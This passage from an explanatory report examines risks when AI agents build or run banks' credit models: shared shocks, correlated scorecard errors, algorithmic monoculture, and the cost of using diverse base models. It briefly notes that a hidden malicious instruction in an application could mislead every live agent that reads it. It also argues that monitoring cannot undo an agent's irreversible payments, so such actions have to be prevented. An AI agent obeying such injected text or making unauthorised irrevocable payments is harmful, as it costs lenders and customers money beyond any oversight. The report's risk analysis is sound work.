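where S is the size of the shock, p is its probability, μ is the average harm from independent mistakes, and 1 − τ is the share of worst cases counted, here 5%. The shock occurs in 3% of cases, so it accounts for three-fifths of the worst 5%. Without it, the figure would fall to 0.15. No number of extra agents can remove the other 0.60.

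The floor follows from assuming that one shock hits every agent at once. Nagaraj and Lee do not estimate how often that happens. They chose all their parameters for illustration, and they point out that a firm's whole history may contain one such event or none.

The result also applies more directly to live agents than to the models they build. A malicious instruction hidden in an application could mislead every live agent that reads it, but it can't change a frozen scorecard. Scorecards written by the same agent share only the faults they started with, though a recession could expose those faults in all of them at once.

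### When nobody can undo the harm

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that monitoring cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. In their example, an agent makes an irrevocable payment of at least $50,000 in 0.594% of sessions. The bank's limit is an average loss of $2,500 over the worst 1% of sessions. The irrevocable payments make up at least 59.4% of that worst 1%, so the average is at least

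$$\$50{,}000 \times 0.594 \approx \$29{,}700$$

however quickly the bank detects a payment afterwards. To meet the limit, the bank has to make most of these payments impossible, for example by withholding the permission to send them. In a fleet, it can also reduce the share of agents exposed to the shared shock. Halving that share lowers the shock's contribution by as much as halving the chance that an exposed agent carries out the action.

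The proof assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result depends heavily on this assumption. If reviewers could block a share q of the payments beforehand, the minimum would fall to (1 − q) times $29,700. If they blocked more than about 92%, the minimum would drop below $2,500, and the proof would no longer rule out the agent.

For the card lender, this is an argument against relying on monitoring, but other parts of MRM can still prevent harm. For example, a gate that blocks an unvalidated decline rule from loading stops the rule before it turns anyone away.

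### Refused by every lender

Similar models at different lenders create a problem that no single lender can see. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm or very similar ones. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 creditworthy people each apply to three lenders.

| Lenders' models | Wrong refusals at each lender | People refused by all three |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three models with independent errors | 20% | 80 |
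| One shared model | 20% | 2,000 |
| One shared model that is twice as accurate | 10% | 1,000 |

The better shared model halves every lender's mistakes but leaves more than twelve times as many good applicants without any loan. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises the more general result, from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), that welfare can fall even if the shared algorithm beats every alternative each firm has.

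When only one lender wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant can borrow from another and build a repayment record there. If every lender refuses the same person, none of them receives the repayment data that would reveal the mistake, so it can persist through several generations of scorecards.

Most research on whether systems with shared components reject the same people comes from hiring. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits a 2022 paper by Bommasani and others with a measure of how far this happens. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined 4 million job applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. The comparison with chance matters because ten independent decisions that each rejected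 about 72% of applicants would also reject about 4% from all ten. Some of the excess may be justified, because a person unqualified for one job is often unqualified for similar ones.

Not everyone thinks monoculture is a serious problem. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) models a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare, although a small total loss can still be large for the people shut out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden, a philosopher, and Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, reject the quick analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop. They find more force in the objection that a single algorithm uses less information than several different ones.

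Shared models also have an advantage in lending, which complicates the case for variety. If three lenders use models that err independently, and each wrongly approves 20% of applicants who are bad risks, 49% of those applicants will get a loan from at least one lender. If the lenders share one model, only 20% will. Using different models gives good applicants more chances of approval, but also gives more chances to people who will end up with a debt they can't repay.

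### Do agents on one base model build similar credit models?

No published study appears to have given many agents the same lending data and directly measured how correlated their scorecards' errors were, so ρ is unknown for agent-built credit models.

The closest comparison comes from social science. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times from scratch, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. The researchers recorded up to 174 choices per analysis, such as which countries to include. They measured the similarity of each pair of analyses by dividing the number of choices the two shared by the number that appeared in either.

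| Pair of analyses | Typical overlap |
|---|---:|
| Two by Codex | 70% |
| Two by Claude Code | About 45% |
| Two by human teams | About 45% |
| One by Codex, one by Claude Code | 55% |
| One by Codex, one by a human team | 45% |
| One by Claude Code, one by a human team | 38% |

Codex's choices were much more uniform than people's, while Claude Code's were about as varied as people's. But the two agents resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams, even though different companies make them. Both included Eastern Europe in only 5% to 10% of runs, compared with 25% of human teams. If lenders' agents left out the same kinds of customers, switching AI suppliers would not help those customers much. The overlap figures include pairs from the same run or team, so they overstate how similar separate attempts are.

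Language models also have consistent coding habits. In *Token Signatures of Code*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 440,000 first drafts of modelling programs from ten language models. A simple classifier easily separated batches from different models but could not tell apart two batches from the same model. The strongest clue in one comparison was a setting for creating folders, which does not affect who gets credit.

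Agents seem to repeat their overall strategy more than the details. In a biology task described in *AutoScientists* (2026), three separate runs made the same two changes to the starting model, but one used fifteen outside predictors and the other two used seven. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) finds that language models can reach different conclusions from the same data and recommends using models from at least two providers.

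Models can have different scores and still make correlated errors. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated identical runs, the AUCs of any two resulting models differed by 0.0147 on average. But every agent had received the same mislabelled departure time, so even very different models could share that flaw.

A lender could measure how similar the scorecards built by the same AI are. It could have two base models each build 20 scorecards in fresh sessions, then compare both sets with scorecards that people built. For each customer group, it would subtract actual defaults from predicted ones and check how often the scorecards erred in the same direction. It would also count the good payers whom all 20 scorecards in a set refused. The 40 scorecards would cost about $12,000 to $17,000 at the price per line of the large software rewrites.

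### What supervisors asked in 2026

Supervisors have become more concerned about shared AI suppliers, but mainly because of attacks and loss of control. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), published in October, is based on six unnamed sources. Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Sources also expected that banks would have to pay more attention to their dependence on outside technology providers.

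Depending on a supplier's service is different from having models similar to other lenders'. If the supplier goes offline, a prompt that approves applicants stops working, but a frozen scorecard keeps working. If a lender changes supplier, its old scorecards are still as similar as before to those of other lenders that used the same agent. Supervisors would therefore need to know which base model built each live system, as well as which suppliers each bank uses. Banks could report the base model from the builder-version field in their inventories, but only a supervisor could combine the answers.

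### Don't banks share all this already?

Errors in lenders' models have always been correlated to some degree, because lenders buy data from the same credit bureaus, use the same commercial scores and hire people who learned from the same textbooks. It is therefore misleading to compare agent-built models with perfectly independent ones.

The variance formula supports this reply up to a point. With 100 models, raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 more than triples the standard deviation of the average error, while raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.4 increases that standard deviation by only 15%. If lenders' errors are already strongly correlated, any further correlation from a shared builder therefore has a smaller effect.

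Lenders that share data suppliers can still differ in their developers' choice of customers, inputs and definition of default. Builder agents take over those choices, so using the same base model may remove these differences too. Lenders also have decades of experience with the weaknesses of bureau data, but hardly any with the tendencies of a base model released this year. The similarity that shared data already creates is a good reason to measure how much agents add, but not to assume that they add none.

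### What diversity would cost

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, moving half the agents to a second base model reduces the expected shortfall only modestly, from 0.75 to 0.66. This assumes the second model's shocks are independent of the first's and equally likely. Each shock then hits only half the agents, but the chance of at least one shock nearly doubles, from 3% to 5.9%. With four base models, the expected shortfall would be 0.43.

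Nagaraj and Lee show that agents on different base models can still create a shared risk if they read each other's output and follow one another more closely under stress. Whether agents behave this way is untested. In a herding experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), which the monograph cites, language models followed their own information more often than finance professionals had.

A second base model also takes reviewers' time. If the lender can finish 60 reviews before the next update and splits them evenly between two base models, finding no faults rules out fault rates above about 9.5% for each model, compared with about 5% if all 60 reviews go to one model. For a small lender, that is probably a bad trade, especially if the second model is weaker.

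Variety need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* points to research showing that many tasks have numerous equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. But asking an agent to be different may not be enough. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites a 2026 experiment in which language models remained as similar as before even when they earned more by diverging. The lender should therefore check how much the decisions differ.

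A lender could, for example, keep an older scorecard that people built and run it in the background on every applicant. If the agent's scorecard refuses someone whom the equally accurate older one would comfortably approve, the refusal depends on which model the lender chose. A member of staff could then review the application before the lender sends the refusal.
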